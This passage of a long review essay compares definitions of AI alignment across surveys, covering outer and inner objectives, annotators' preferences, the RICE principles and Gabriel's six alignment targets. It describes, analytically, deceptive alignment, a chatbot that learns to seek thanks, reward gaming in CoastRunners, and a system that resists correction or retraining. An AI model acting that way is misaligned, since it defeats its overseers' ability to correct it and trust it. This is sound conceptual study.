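Epsilon-value alignment is stricter in one respect, since a policy has to come close to the best possible return in every state. Within this field, Sierra and colleagues suggest looking at how much the preferences vary, and Montes and Sierra mention scoring every state along the way and taking the minimum. In the hospital example, taking the minimum over the steps reverses the ranking, since confirming first scores 0 and cancelling at once scores −0.9. But a minimum doesn't account for probability,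 so a rule that leads to a lost operation once in a century would score no better than one that leads to it every week.

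## How surveys of large language models define alignment

People who work on large language models often use "alignment" to mean the second stage of training. In the first stage, called pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It then tends to continue a text instead of responding to it, so a question about headaches may produce more questions about headaches. In the second stage, developers train the model further, often by RLHF, to answer questions and follow instructions.

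Surveys of large language models tend to include training in their definition of alignment. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the alignment problem "involves fine-tuning or adjusting a base model" with feedback from human experts. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on two kinds of training, "instruction alignment" and "human preference alignment". It also notes that "alignment" traditionally meant something else in this field, such as matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of an English one.

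### Outer and inner objectives

Shen and colleagues define AI alignment as ensuring that "both the outer and inner objectives of AI agents align with human values". Designers set the outer objectives, while the inner objectives are the ones the system actually pursues. Shen and colleagues wanted a broader definition because they thought earlier reviews had concentrated on outer alignment and neglected the rest. They admit that their definition is "somewhat imprecise" because it doesn't specify human values. Values are hard to specify partly because they are usually qualitative, whereas a training objective has to be something a computer can calculate.

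Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to advise patients, using their ratings of its replies, and patients give the highest ratings to replies that tell them not to worry. The chatbot learns to reassure everybody, including a patient with the early signs of a stroke. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the chatbot pursues its training objective but the objective is wrong.

The hospital then asks doctors to do the rating, and they reward only good medical advice. In the training conversations, all the patients thank the chatbot when its advice is good. The chatbot might learn to seek thanks, since this would earn the same ratings as trying to give good advice. When it later meets a patient who doesn't want to hear about strokes, it tells them not to worry. This time the training objective was right but the chatbot learned a different one, so inner alignment has failed.

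The patient gets the same bad reply from both chatbots, but the hospital would have to fix them differently. The chatbot trained on patients' ratings needs different ratings, while the one trained on doctors' ratings needs training conversations in which good advice annoys people. Shen and colleagues warn that the distinction is often unclear in practice. Here, one could also blame the second chatbot's failure on the people who designed the doctors' ratings, because they left out patients who dislike good advice.

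A chatbot that seeks patients' thanks instead of trying to give good advice is an example of what Shen and colleagues call proxy alignment. They describe two other failures of inner alignment. In approximate alignment, the system learns nearly the right objective but can't represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, a system with the wrong objective behaves well only because of some limitation. For example, a chatbot that seeks thanks might give honest advice because it can't yet tell what each patient wants to hear. A more capable version could tell, and would give worse advice.

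Deceptive alignment, as Hendrycks describes it, is a special case of proxy alignment. Shen and colleagues list three conditions for it, which they take from Hubinger and colleagues. The system must have an objective that extends beyond its next training update, understand the training objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

### From human values to annotators' preferences

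Shen and colleagues set the target as human values in their definition, but they replace it when they turn to methods. They say that a thorough discussion of values is beyond their scope, and adopt three goals for language models from the AI company Anthropic:

- Helpfulness: the model performs harmless tasks and answers harmless questions concisely, efficiently and clearly.
- Honesty: it gives accurate information, says how uncertain it is, and doesn't misrepresent itself or its abilities.
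- Harmlessness: it politely refuses harmful requests and never produces harmful content, whatever the input.

These are reasonable goals for an assistant, but they cover only a small part of human values. Shen and colleagues quote a definition of values as standards that "act as a guiding principle in the life of persons". Loyalty to one's family can be such a principle, and none of the three goals covers it. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, call the three goals "context-less and generic". They want developers to also consider what a model must know or be able to do for its purpose, and whether it serves the general public, a small group or a single person.

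The alignment target changes again in training. Shen and colleagues write that methods based on RLHF "use human preferences as a proxy to specify human values". In practice, these preferences come from annotators, whom developers ask to compare replies. Training therefore rewards honesty only to the extent that annotators recognise and prefer it. An annotator who knows little medicine, for example, may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people can't give useful feedback on tasks they can't judge, and that one reward model can hardly represent the values of a diverse society.

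Shen and colleagues' chapter on evaluation covers factuality, ethics, toxicity, bias and general quality, which they describe as aspects of outer alignment. In one test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model is given an instruction with two replies written by people and picks the one that people prefer. A model that passes can recognise an honest reply but might still give a dishonest one. The chapter offers no test of inner objectives, although half of the definition is about them. Elsewhere in the survey, they describe proposed experiments. One would train an agent in a setting where several goals explain the reward equally well, then separate the goals to see which one it pursues, much as in the CoinRun experiment.

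### Expectations, intentions and datasets

Other surveys start from different targets but also end up with annotators' choices or substitutes for them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of aligning large language models with "human expectations". It doesn't formally define expectations, and it also mentions human values and human preferences as targets.

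Defining alignment as meeting people's expectations makes it include knowledge and skill. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list under "Alignment Evaluation" include school mathematics problems, programming exercises and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. A model that learned more chemistry would therefore score better on alignment, though Christiano would say only that it had become more competent. The higher score is consistent with the definition, since people who ask a chemistry question expect a correct answer.

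In some of the research that Wang and colleagues review, alignment means little more than answering a prompt instead of continuing it. AlShikh and colleagues measured the share of a model's outputs that looked like answers, and found that the language model LLaMA needed only about 8,000 training examples to score highly. The measure doesn't assess whether the answers are true or harmless.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose "human intentions" as the target. They say preference learning works because feedback on a model's outputs "reflects the preferences and thus specifies the intentions of humans". Inferring intentions from preferences is a large step, because the two can differ. The hospital's patients preferred reassuring replies, but they presumably intended to find out whether they were ill.

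It is also unclear whose intentions these are. Jiang and colleagues warn that "misalignment between labelers and researchers" can lower the quality of the feedback. They advise researchers to stay in touch with labelers so that the annotations match the researchers' intentions, which would make the researchers the people whose intentions the model is meant to follow.

Some of the "human preferences" in the survey by Jiang and colleagues come from developers' rules of thumb, such as that larger models give better replies than smaller ones, or that people prefer replies from GPT-4 to replies from GPT-3.5. A program can use these rules to label thousands of pairs of replies without a person reading them. Jiang and colleagues count these labels as simulated human feedback, and concede that they are noisy.

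Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the target a mathematical form. An oracle, meaning an ideal judge, assigns each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a reward "reflecting human preferences". Training should then find the policy *π* with the highest average value of

*r*<sub>oracle</sub>(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)]

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>. If *β* is 0.1 and the new model gives a certain reply 20 times as often as the original did, the penalty lowers that reply's reward by about 0.3.

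Song says the penalty prevents the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. An oracle that accurately reflected human preferences would have no such flaws, so the penalty is needed mainly because developers have to use an estimate instead. The statement of the goal therefore includes a correction for a limitation of the method.

Song then describes training as adjusting a model until its implicit preferences "match the explicit signals encoded in the alignment dataset". Those signals increasingly come from other language models, which are cheaper than people, and in one method the model rewards itself. Models used as judges tend to favour long replies, replies from their own family of models, and whichever reply comes first. Song still treats these biases as errors, because the oracle remains the standard, but developers can't consult the oracle to measure them. In 2023, Shen and colleagues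 similarly warned that models which judge each other may favour the standards they share over correct human values.

### Turning Christiano's phrase into a number

The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* starts from Christiano's definition and arrives at a measurable gap. Besides the strict criterion of matching utilities, it has a weaker one, which requires only that whenever the human prefers one action to another, the AI does too. To measure misalignment, the thesis takes pairs of actions and averages this quantity:

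|[*U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*<sub>1</sub>) − *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*<sub>2</sub>)] − [*U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*<sub>1</sub>) − *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*<sub>2</sub>)]|

This is the difference between how strongly the human prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> and how strongly the AI does. If it is 0 for every pair, the AI ranks all actions as the human does. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better ranking. Suppose a patient values the reply "see a doctor" at 0.6 and the reply "get some rest" at 0.5, and compare two chatbots:

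| | "See a doctor" | "Get some rest" | Gap | Same order as the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | No |
| Chatbot Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes |

Chatbot Q meets the weaker criterion and gives the reply the patient wants, but it is the more misaligned of the two under the formula.

A person's utilities can't be observed directly, so the thesis uses a reward model trained to reproduce the scores in a dataset. For testing, it treats instruction following as the key sign of alignment. Its benchmark, FollowBench, starts with a simple instruction and adds one constraint at a time, up to five levels of difficulty. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples to imitate. Strong language models judge the harder open-ended cases. Meeting five constraints at once is useful, but a model could do it for any motive, so success doesn't show whether the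 model has the motive Christiano's phrase was about.

The thesis also includes under alignment a method for updating the facts stored in a model, and improvements in answering questions and solving mathematics problems.

| Survey | Stated target | Principal | Methods covered | Left out or left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | "human values" | Humans in general, or "developers and users" | Learning from feedback, supervising very capable models, inner alignment, interpretability, evaluation | How to choose between conflicting values |
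| Wang and colleagues | "human expectations" | Mostly users | Collecting instructions, training on them, learning from preferences, evaluation | Inner alignment and interpretability |
| Jiang and colleagues | "human intentions" | Annotators, supervised by researchers | Collecting, modelling and using preferences, evaluation | Supervising very capable models, deceptive alignment and plural preferences |
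| *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* | What H "wants" | An unspecified human, H | Generating training data, updating facts, learning from preferences, testing instruction following | Inner alignment and interpretability |
| Song | "human preferences" | Whoever or whatever judges the replies | Generating replies, judging them and turning the judgements into training signals | Details of optimisation, and open problems with agents and changing objectives |

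The five targets differ, but the training methods overlap heavily. For example, all five works cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The same procedure therefore counts as aligning a model with values, expectations, intentions, wants or preferences, depending on the survey.

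### The empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" works much like what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can fill with their own. Such a term can unite people behind an aim that sounds agreeable because nobody has said what the aim is. They found researchers who took alignment to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals or norms of communication.

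Developers have to resolve this vagueness when they train a model. They must decide which behaviours matter, write instructions for annotators, and hire the annotators. Kirk and colleagues say that the question of which values to use then becomes one of whose. If developers don't disclose whose values they used, people may mistake the views of a few American crowdworkers for universal human values.

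Naming more specific goals doesn't necessarily make a definition of alignment clearer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless but chose not to define either word. They wrote that they mostly left the interpretation to their crowdworkers.

Kirk and colleagues propose that anyone who collects data for alignment should report two choices. One is whether the data concern a broad quality, such as which reply is better, or specific ones, such as honesty. The other is whether the definitions are prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive definitions give annotators detailed guidelines and treat disagreement as error, while descriptive ones let annotators use their own understanding and treat disagreement as information. Existing projects fall into all four combinations:

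| | Broad quality | Specific qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Annotators choose the better summary, using detailed guidelines on what makes a summary good | Annotators judge safety by objectives based on Google's AI Principles |
| Descriptive | Internet users choose the "better" of two chatbots' replies, without a definition of "better" | Crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness as they see fit |

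Kirk and colleagues don't recommend any one combination, and they accept that some qualities hardly need defining. They quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. The length of a reply is similarly obvious, but its harmlessness needs a definition.

With this remedy, readers would learn only what a dataset was meant to capture, not whether that was the right goal or whether the trained model has learned it. For example, the hospital could report accurately that doctors had rated its chatbot under strict guidelines, and the chatbot might still be optimizing for thanks.

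More recent evidence suggests that the vagueness has persisted. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language technology. Annotators labelled each paper's alignment target from its title and abstract. The most common label was "underspecified", though some of these papers may specify a target in the main text. When Dönmez and Falenska read a selection more closely, they found that authors rarely gave theoretical reasons for their choices. The most common approach they discuss, found in 75 papers, treats alignment as optimising for preferences. Dönmez and Falenska ask authors to state the behaviour they want, the values, morals or norms behind it, the method, and the theory that justifies these choices. This is more demanding than Kirk and colleagues' proposal,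 because authors would have to defend their choices as well as report them.

### In defence of definitions tied to methods

A definition tied to a training method has the advantage of being testable. Hardly any result could disprove a company's claim that its model is aligned with human values. But if the company says that annotators given certain guidelines preferred its model's replies to another model's 70% of the time, other people can repeat the comparison and may get a different figure. Despite their criticism, Kirk and colleagues agree that nobody can steer a model without some measurable signal.

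Bai and colleagues' decision not to define "harmless" also looks better from this point of view. Their stated goal was to find out how well their training techniques worked. If a technique can make a model match what one group of people means by "harmless", it can probably do the same for a more carefully chosen group. Researchers can therefore make progress on the techniques before anyone settles what "harmless" should mean.

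However, tests of this kind show only whether a model has met the chosen target. Shen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, according to which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, AI judges favour long replies, so a model can win more comparisons just by writing more. Researchers noticed this bias, and the 2025 thesis reports win rates that control for length. The correction counts in favour of testable definitions, since nobody could have corrected a vague claim about human values in this way. But the researchers could notice the bias only because they already had some idea of a good reply that didn't come from the judge.

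## The survey that lists robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality

The survey by Ji and colleagues covers robots, game-playing programs and government policy as well as language models. It first appeared as a preprint in October 2023, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2026. It defines alignment as aiming to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values".

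The definition is about conduct rather than motive, although a footnote on training extends "behavior" to include a system's internal reasoning. It names both intentions and values as targets, but doesn't specify what a system should do when somebody intends something that goes against human values. Ji and colleagues expand on the definition with four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They list the same four in a shorter Chinese version, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*.

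### Four ways for one system to fail

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The system could violate any one of the four principles while satisfying the other three.

Robustness means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Ji and colleagues include rare events that nobody planned for, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model cause harm. The hospital's system might rank patients well until the laboratory began reporting blood sugar in different units, and then send a patient with a diabetic emergency to the back of the queue. It would lack only robustness if the staff could see what had gone wrong and move the patient forward, and if its priorities were still fair.

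Interpretability means that people can understand a system's decisions and that the system doesn't hide or misstate its reasoning. A system that ranks patients would lack only interpretability if its rankings were correct and doctors could overrule them, but nobody could find out why it put one patient ahead of another.

Controllability means that people can direct a system and intervene when necessary. Ji and colleagues focus on helping people supervise systems whose work is hard to judge, and on corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its objective. If a doctor moved a patient up the queue, and the hospital's system honestly explained why its own order was better and moved the patient back down, the system would lack only controllability, even if it was right about the order.

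Ethicality means that a system upholds society's norms and values in its decisions and actions. Violations include bias against a group, harm to individuals, and leaving some people out when combining everyone's preferences. If a hospital told its AI system to favour patients with private insurance, and the system did so reliably, openly and under full human control, it would lack only ethicality.

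Ethicality is the vaguest of the four. Ji and colleagues summarise it partly as adherence to "global moral standards", but they also cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern society has no unified standard of value. They look for common ground in social psychology, such as Shalom Schwartz's surveys in 20 countries, which identified ten values that people recognise across cultures. They concede that such findings may not hold in other times and places. Even if they did, the hospital would still need to know which value comes first when two conflict.

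### Means or requirements?

Ji and colleagues write that the principles are "not end goals in themselves but intermediate objectives in service of alignment". In the same passage, they also describe the principles as characteristics that an aligned system should have. These descriptions can lead to different conclusions about whether a system is aligned. Suppose the hospital's system ranks patients perfectly for twenty years and nobody ever finds out how. The system is aligned if interpretability is only an intermediate objective, though the hospital took a risk in trusting it, but it falls short if every aligned system should be interpretable.

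The "intermediate" reading fits the survey's arguments better. Ji and colleagues want interpretability because a dishonest system could pass tests of its behaviour, and because people can more easily supervise a system whose decisions they understand. Both reasons concern what people can find out about a system, so interpretability mostly provides evidence of alignment. The requirement of truthful reasoning is different, because a system that gives patients false reasons for its decisions treats them badly even if the decisions are correct.

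The four principles together also seem to fall short of the one-sentence definition. Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot that gives medical advice, and gets one that tells every patient to phone a nurse. It is reliable and easy to understand, the staff can change or stop it at any time, and it does nothing unethical, but it doesn't do what the hospital intended. This could perhaps count as a failure of controllability, since people are supposed to be able to direct the system. Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's three goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a standard of "narrowly defined safety", which they aim to expand with controllability and robustness, but they don't include helpfulness as a separate principle.

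### When the controller orders a wrong

Controllability and ethicality can conflict. If a hospital's director orders an AI system to put donors first, a controllable system should follow the order and an ethical one should refuse. Ji and colleagues list the principles "in no particular order", so the list doesn't show which should take priority.

Corrigibility partly resolves the conflict between controllability and ethicality, because a system can refuse an order and still let people switch it off. However, corrigibility also means accepting a new objective, so the director could have the system retrained to favour donors. The system would then have to either violate controllability by resisting or accept an objective that would soon lead it to violate ethicality.

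The conflict would disappear if only well-meaning people could give orders or retrain systems. Ji and colleagues write from the standpoint of "human governors and designers", and they rely partly on regulators and auditors to constrain developers. That may work well when a hospital director gives the orders, but it is less reassuring when the person giving them also controls the regulator.

### The alignment cycle

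Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a process that developers repeat, which they call the alignment cycle:

1. Developers specify the alignment requirements, meaning which forms of the four principles they want, in which settings, and how they will measure them. The hospital might require that a change of laboratory units never alters the order of patients.
2. In learning from feedback, they use people's judgements to train the system on a given set of situations.
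3. In learning under distribution shift, they try to ensure that the system stays aligned when the situations change. For example, they might add deliberately misleading patient records to the training data.
4. In assurance, they gather evidence about the trained system by testing it, trying to provoke failures, examining its inner workings and checking its conduct against human values.
5. In governance, governments, companies and outside bodies such as auditors make and enforce rules for developing and using the system.
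6. They revise the requirements in the light of what they have learned, and train the system again.

Ji and colleagues call the two kinds of learning forward alignment, and they call assurance and governance backward alignment. The process doesn't strictly follow the numbered order, because they want assurance and governance to continue throughout a system's life, including before and during training.

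Feedback can take the form of labels, rewards, demonstrations or comparisons. Comparisons are easy for people to make, but they don't show how much better one result is than another. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which action A is always worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Someone who accurately compares single results will prefer A 60% of the time, so a system that learns from these comparisons will favour A, even though B is worth 4 on average.

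Ji and colleagues also count the presence of other agents as a distribution shift, because a system trained alone may later have to deal with many other systems and people. They therefore treat training for cooperation as part of alignment. A system could behave well towards its own user and still count as poorly aligned because of what happens when thousands of such systems interact.

### Why not outer and inner alignment?

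The alignment cycle is partly meant to replace the split into outer and inner alignment. Ji and colleagues report criticisms that people understand the split differently and that it creates needless difficulty by singling out problems developers may not have to solve to succeed. Their own categories correspond to what researchers do. Learning from feedback roughly covers outer alignment and learning under distribution shift roughly covers inner alignment, while assurance and governance go beyond both.

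This does make some cases easier to classify. The chatbot that learned to seek patients' thanks was hard to place as an outer or an inner failure, but in the cycle it is a problem of distribution shift, because its training left out patients who dislike good advice.

But the cycle classifies the work of aligning a system rather than its faults. If the hospital discovers that its chatbot is pursuing thanks, "learning under distribution shift" is a field of research that might help, but the term for the fault is "inner misalignment". Ji and colleagues discuss faults such as deceptive alignment separately.

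### How much comes to count as alignment

In one table, Ji and colleagues match 24 lines of work to the four principles, marking each principle as a primary or secondary objective. These are six of the entries:

| Line of work | Robustness | Interpretability | Controllability | Ethicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Secondary | – | Primary | Primary |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Secondary | Secondary | Primary | Secondary |
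| Adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause failure) | Primary | – | Secondary | – |
| Interpretability research | – | Primary | Secondary | – |
| Government regulation | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Rules on releasing open-source models | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

Only the five governance entries have all four principles as primary objectives. Regulators can demand any of the four, but almost any rule about AI could be classified the same way. Ji and colleagues also list governance among the "four main categories of alignment research" in their LessWrong announcement, *AI alignment a comprehensive survey*.

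By the one-sentence definition, alignment concerns how a system behaves. A law can't behave in line with anyone's intentions, and good auditing in a country doesn't make a badly behaved system there aligned. Governance more plausibly contributes to alignment, much as food inspections contribute to clean kitchens. The table is consistent with this reading, since it shows what each line of work is supposed to achieve. But then "alignment research" covers much more than making a system aligned, and a company that says it spends heavily on alignment might be paying for policy staff.

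### The boundary with safety

Ji and colleagues say that alignment makes up a significant part of AI safety. They discuss human values, malicious use and collective action problems as topics near the boundary of alignment. They include human values in alignment through ethicality, so systems must match moral considerations as well as morally neutral preferences about how to carry out a task. Malicious use may fall outside alignment, as it does in the *AI Safety Atlas*.

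Ji and colleagues give a race between developers as an example of a collective action problem. A careful company might want to spend longer on safety checks but fear that a competitor will overtake it. They treat such races as a reason why developers neglect alignment, rather than as a form of misalignment. Yet they include governance in the alignment cycle, and their account of governance covers international and industry agreements to prevent hasty development. They acknowledge that the boundary between alignment and safety is gradually blurring.

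Including robustness further blurs the distinction between alignment and capability. Ji and colleagues say that learning under distribution shift aims to preserve a system's adherence to human intentions and values, not its capabilities. That would separate a chatbot that becomes dishonest with unfamiliar patients from one that becomes confused. But their principle of robustness covers the correctness of a system's objective "in addition to capabilities", so both chatbots violate it. The hospital's system that misread the laboratory's new units had a good objective, and ordinary safety engineers would recognise the problem at once.

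There is still a reason to include robustness in alignment. If a few words from a stranger can make a well-behaved model dangerous, it seems odd to call the model aligned and say it merely has a robustness problem. Hendrycks keeps robustness and alignment separate, and another survey, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), contrasts this arrangement with the one that combines them. It observes that researchers who mean different things by "alignment" often share more specific terms, such as robustness and interpretability. But even these terms are imprecise. According to the same survey, "robustness" can mean coping with unfamiliar data, resisting hostile inputs, or recovering after something has gone wrong.

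### What later writers do with the list

Some later writers treat RICE as a way to measure alignment as well as a list of objectives. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a philosophy paper, lists it among sets of principles proposed "as measurements of AI alignment". But the four principles have no scale or units, and Ji and colleagues leave it to each project's alignment requirements to specify how to measure them. The philosophy paper also mentions FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), which it describes as adding an emphasis on fairness and accountability. Ji and colleagues do include fairness, under ethicality, but accountability usually concerns which people and institutions must answer for a system's effects.

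### Strong and weak alignment

A different response to RICE comes from Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*. They expect methods such as RLHF to produce systems that satisfy the four principles better and better, but they call the result weak alignment. A weakly aligned system acts in line with human values because of its training or instructions, without understanding those values. Strong alignment requires three things:

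- an understanding of what human values are
- the ability to reason about the intentions of people and other agents
- the ability to represent what actions cause

Khamassi and colleagues use "understanding values" to mean grasping what the values mean, though a system doesn't have to do this the way humans do. They consider only moral values, not whether a system carries out a task as its user intended.

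Weak alignment may be enough for simple values. For example, engineers can protect privacy fairly well by listing the kinds of personal data that a system must not reveal. Dignity is harder, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of violating it. A system without a concept of dignity may miss a violation that nobody has pointed out.

Khamassi and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot between September 2023 and early 2024. All three chatbots did well on three questions that explicitly mentioned dignity. One was whether a policeman in South Africa had violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three could also explain Kant's objection to using people merely as means.

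The three chatbots did much worse on four scenarios in which the value at stake was implicit or indirect. In one, a wealthy family at a picnic is missing a pole for its canopy, so two servants take turns holding up the corner. When asked how often the servants should swap, ChatGPT and Copilot proposed timetables and didn't object to using a person as a pole. Gemini's answers varied, and in one it objected on grounds of dignity. Across the four scenarios, Khamassi and colleagues recorded one clear success, two mixed results and nine failures. The success was Copilot's warning that fish in a freezer might have thawed during a week-long power cut.

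These results reveal little about current models, and seven prompts would be a small sample in any year. It is also debatable whether holding up a canopy for pay is an affront to dignity. A more lasting difficulty is that the scenarios test several abilities at once. In one of them, a mayor has to decide whether to keep funding two charities that visit isolated people. The figures show how many people felt that society respected their dignity:

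| | Visited by a charity | Not visited |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 3,900 of 4,500 (87%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Young people | 500 of 500 (100%) | 4,400 of 4,500 (98%) |
| Both groups | 4,400 of 5,000 (88%) | 4,700 of 5,000 (94%) |

Visits are associated with better results in each age group but worse results overall, because most of the people visited are elderly, and elderly people feel less respected to begin with. This is known as Simpson's paradox. Khamassi and colleagues judged that all three chatbots got it wrong by interpreting the combined figures. The error matters morally, since a mayor who made it might close a service that protects people's dignity, but it is still a statistical error. Strong alignment therefore includes a good deal of what Christiano would call competence.

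Strong alignment is also hard to prove. Khamassi and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" by imagining a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese using only a dictionary of which words tend to follow which. Correct answers wouldn't show that the person understood what they meant. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that handled all seven prompts perfectly might still be only weakly aligned.

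They therefore also looked at how language models represent words as lists of numbers. In one OpenAI model, "farness" was among the closest neighbours of "fairness", which suggests that spelling influenced the representation. This flaw is weak evidence about whether a chatbot can recognise an unfair decision.

Khamassi and colleagues acknowledge that the three conditions for strong alignment aren't sufficient for good behaviour. A system could meet all of them and still be misaligned because it ranks values differently or intends to do harm. A skilled con artist, for example, understands what people value, reads their intentions and predicts the effects of a lie, but lacks the right motive. On motive, they say only that strong alignment would be more likely if AI systems had the intention to align.

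They argue for understanding mainly because weakly aligned systems may fail in new or ambiguous situations. That makes strong alignment partly a hypothesis about robustness, namely that a system has to understand values to keep acting ethically in unfamiliar cases. If the hypothesis is right, developers who want both robustness and ethicality will need to build systems that understand values, even though understanding isn't one of the four principles.

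## Gabriel's account of six things AI could be aligned with

Ji and colleagues do not say what should happen when intentions and values conflict. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, had already addressed that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He compares six possible targets for alignment and concludes that moral principles should decide how far an AI system follows the other five.

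### The simple thesis

Gabriel begins by describing the "simple thesis", which holds that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. Some of its supporters also assume that the philosophical questions can wait.

Gabriel doubts the thesis because a training method may suit some moral theories better than others. Under act utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. This means maximising a total, as reinforcement learning does, so the theory should be comparatively easy to build into an agent. Rights are harder, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would do more good overall. If engineers subtracted 100 points for each violation, the agent would still violate a right to gain 101. They could instead forbid certain actions outright, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify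 every constraint in advance, and that agents tend to respect such constraints only approximately.

Kantian theories are even harder, because an agent would have to understand what a reason is and test its reasons before acting. Few systems could do anything like this in 2020. Language models have weakened that part of the argument, because developers can now train a model on written principles and revise those principles later.

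But training language models has also produced new evidence for Gabriel's doubt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard way of fitting a reward model amounts, under ideal conditions, to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a voter prefers it to one of the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a chatbot trained on these preferences would lean towards red, although most of the group like blue best. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. In that case blue wins, because three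 of the five people prefer it to either alternative.

A decision about how to process data can therefore determine whether a chatbot follows the majority or looks for a compromise. This shows that the usual methods aren't neutral, but a defender of the simple thesis could reply that people can choose the voting rule later too. Gabriel concludes only that openness to many values is a good aim but one that engineers may have to design for, which is compatible with that reply.

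Engineers also cannot avoid the choice by having machines learn values from data. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) discusses the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's judgements about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with high status. A machine that learned from these answers would acquire values that are popular but hard to justify.

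### From instructions to revealed preferences

Gabriel discusses the six targets mainly for one person and one agent. Suppose Tom asks an AI assistant for a meal plan to lose as much weight as possible before his sister's wedding next month.

An agent aligned with instructions does what Tom tells it to do. If it takes his request literally, it gives him a plan with hardly any food in it. Gabriel illustrates this with an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for its score, so it circled collecting points and never finished the race.

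An agent aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means. Tom presumably means to be well enough to enjoy the wedding, so the assistant suggests something milder. To work this out, it needs to know a lot about language, culture and what people take for granted. But a clear intention can still be a bad one. If Tom has read that near-fasting is safe and explains that this is exactly what he has in mind, the assistant has no misunderstanding to correct and helps him do it. People will also have formed no intention about some choices, especially if AI systems act faster than people can direct them.

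In such cases, an agent can follow revealed preferences and do "what my behaviour reveals I prefer". Tom's assistant notices that he skips lunch and leaves half his dinner, so it infers that he prefers to eat less and cuts his grocery order. By watching other people too, it could avoid doing things that nobody wants. Gabriel acknowledges that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and adds that behaviour reveals little about rare situations. Tom has never fainted from hunger, so his past choices don't show what he would want the assistant to do if he did.

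Gabriel's main objections to revealed preferences are moral:

- People prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, may be addicted, may care too much about the immediate present, or may want to hurt themselves. Any of these could explain Tom's skipped lunches, and the assistant would respond to all of them by ordering less food.
- People have preferences about how others behave. If Tom complains whenever his partner eats dessert, the assistant might stop buying it. Gabriel has graver cases in mind, such as people who object to others' sexuality or want to see them suffer.
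- People adapt to deprivation. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to having less. If Tom grew up without enough food, he may have stopped expecting proper meals, and an assistant that followed his preferences would keep him on the rations he has learned to accept.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and some critics now reject preferences of any kind as the target of alignment.

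### From informed preferences to values

An agent aligned with informed preferences follows the wishes a person would have if they reasoned well and knew the relevant facts. This deals with mistakes, since Tom would probably drop the idea of near-fasting if he knew the risks. However, working out what he would want takes more than observing what he does. Gabriel also follows David Hume in holding that knowledge and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, so a fully informed Tom might still care more about being thin than about his health.

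Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, reply that rationality also requires worthwhile goals, so devoting one's life to counting blades of grass would be irrational. Gabriel prefers not to rely on this view, because philosophers disagree about whether goals can be rational or irrational at all and, if they can, which ones are rational.

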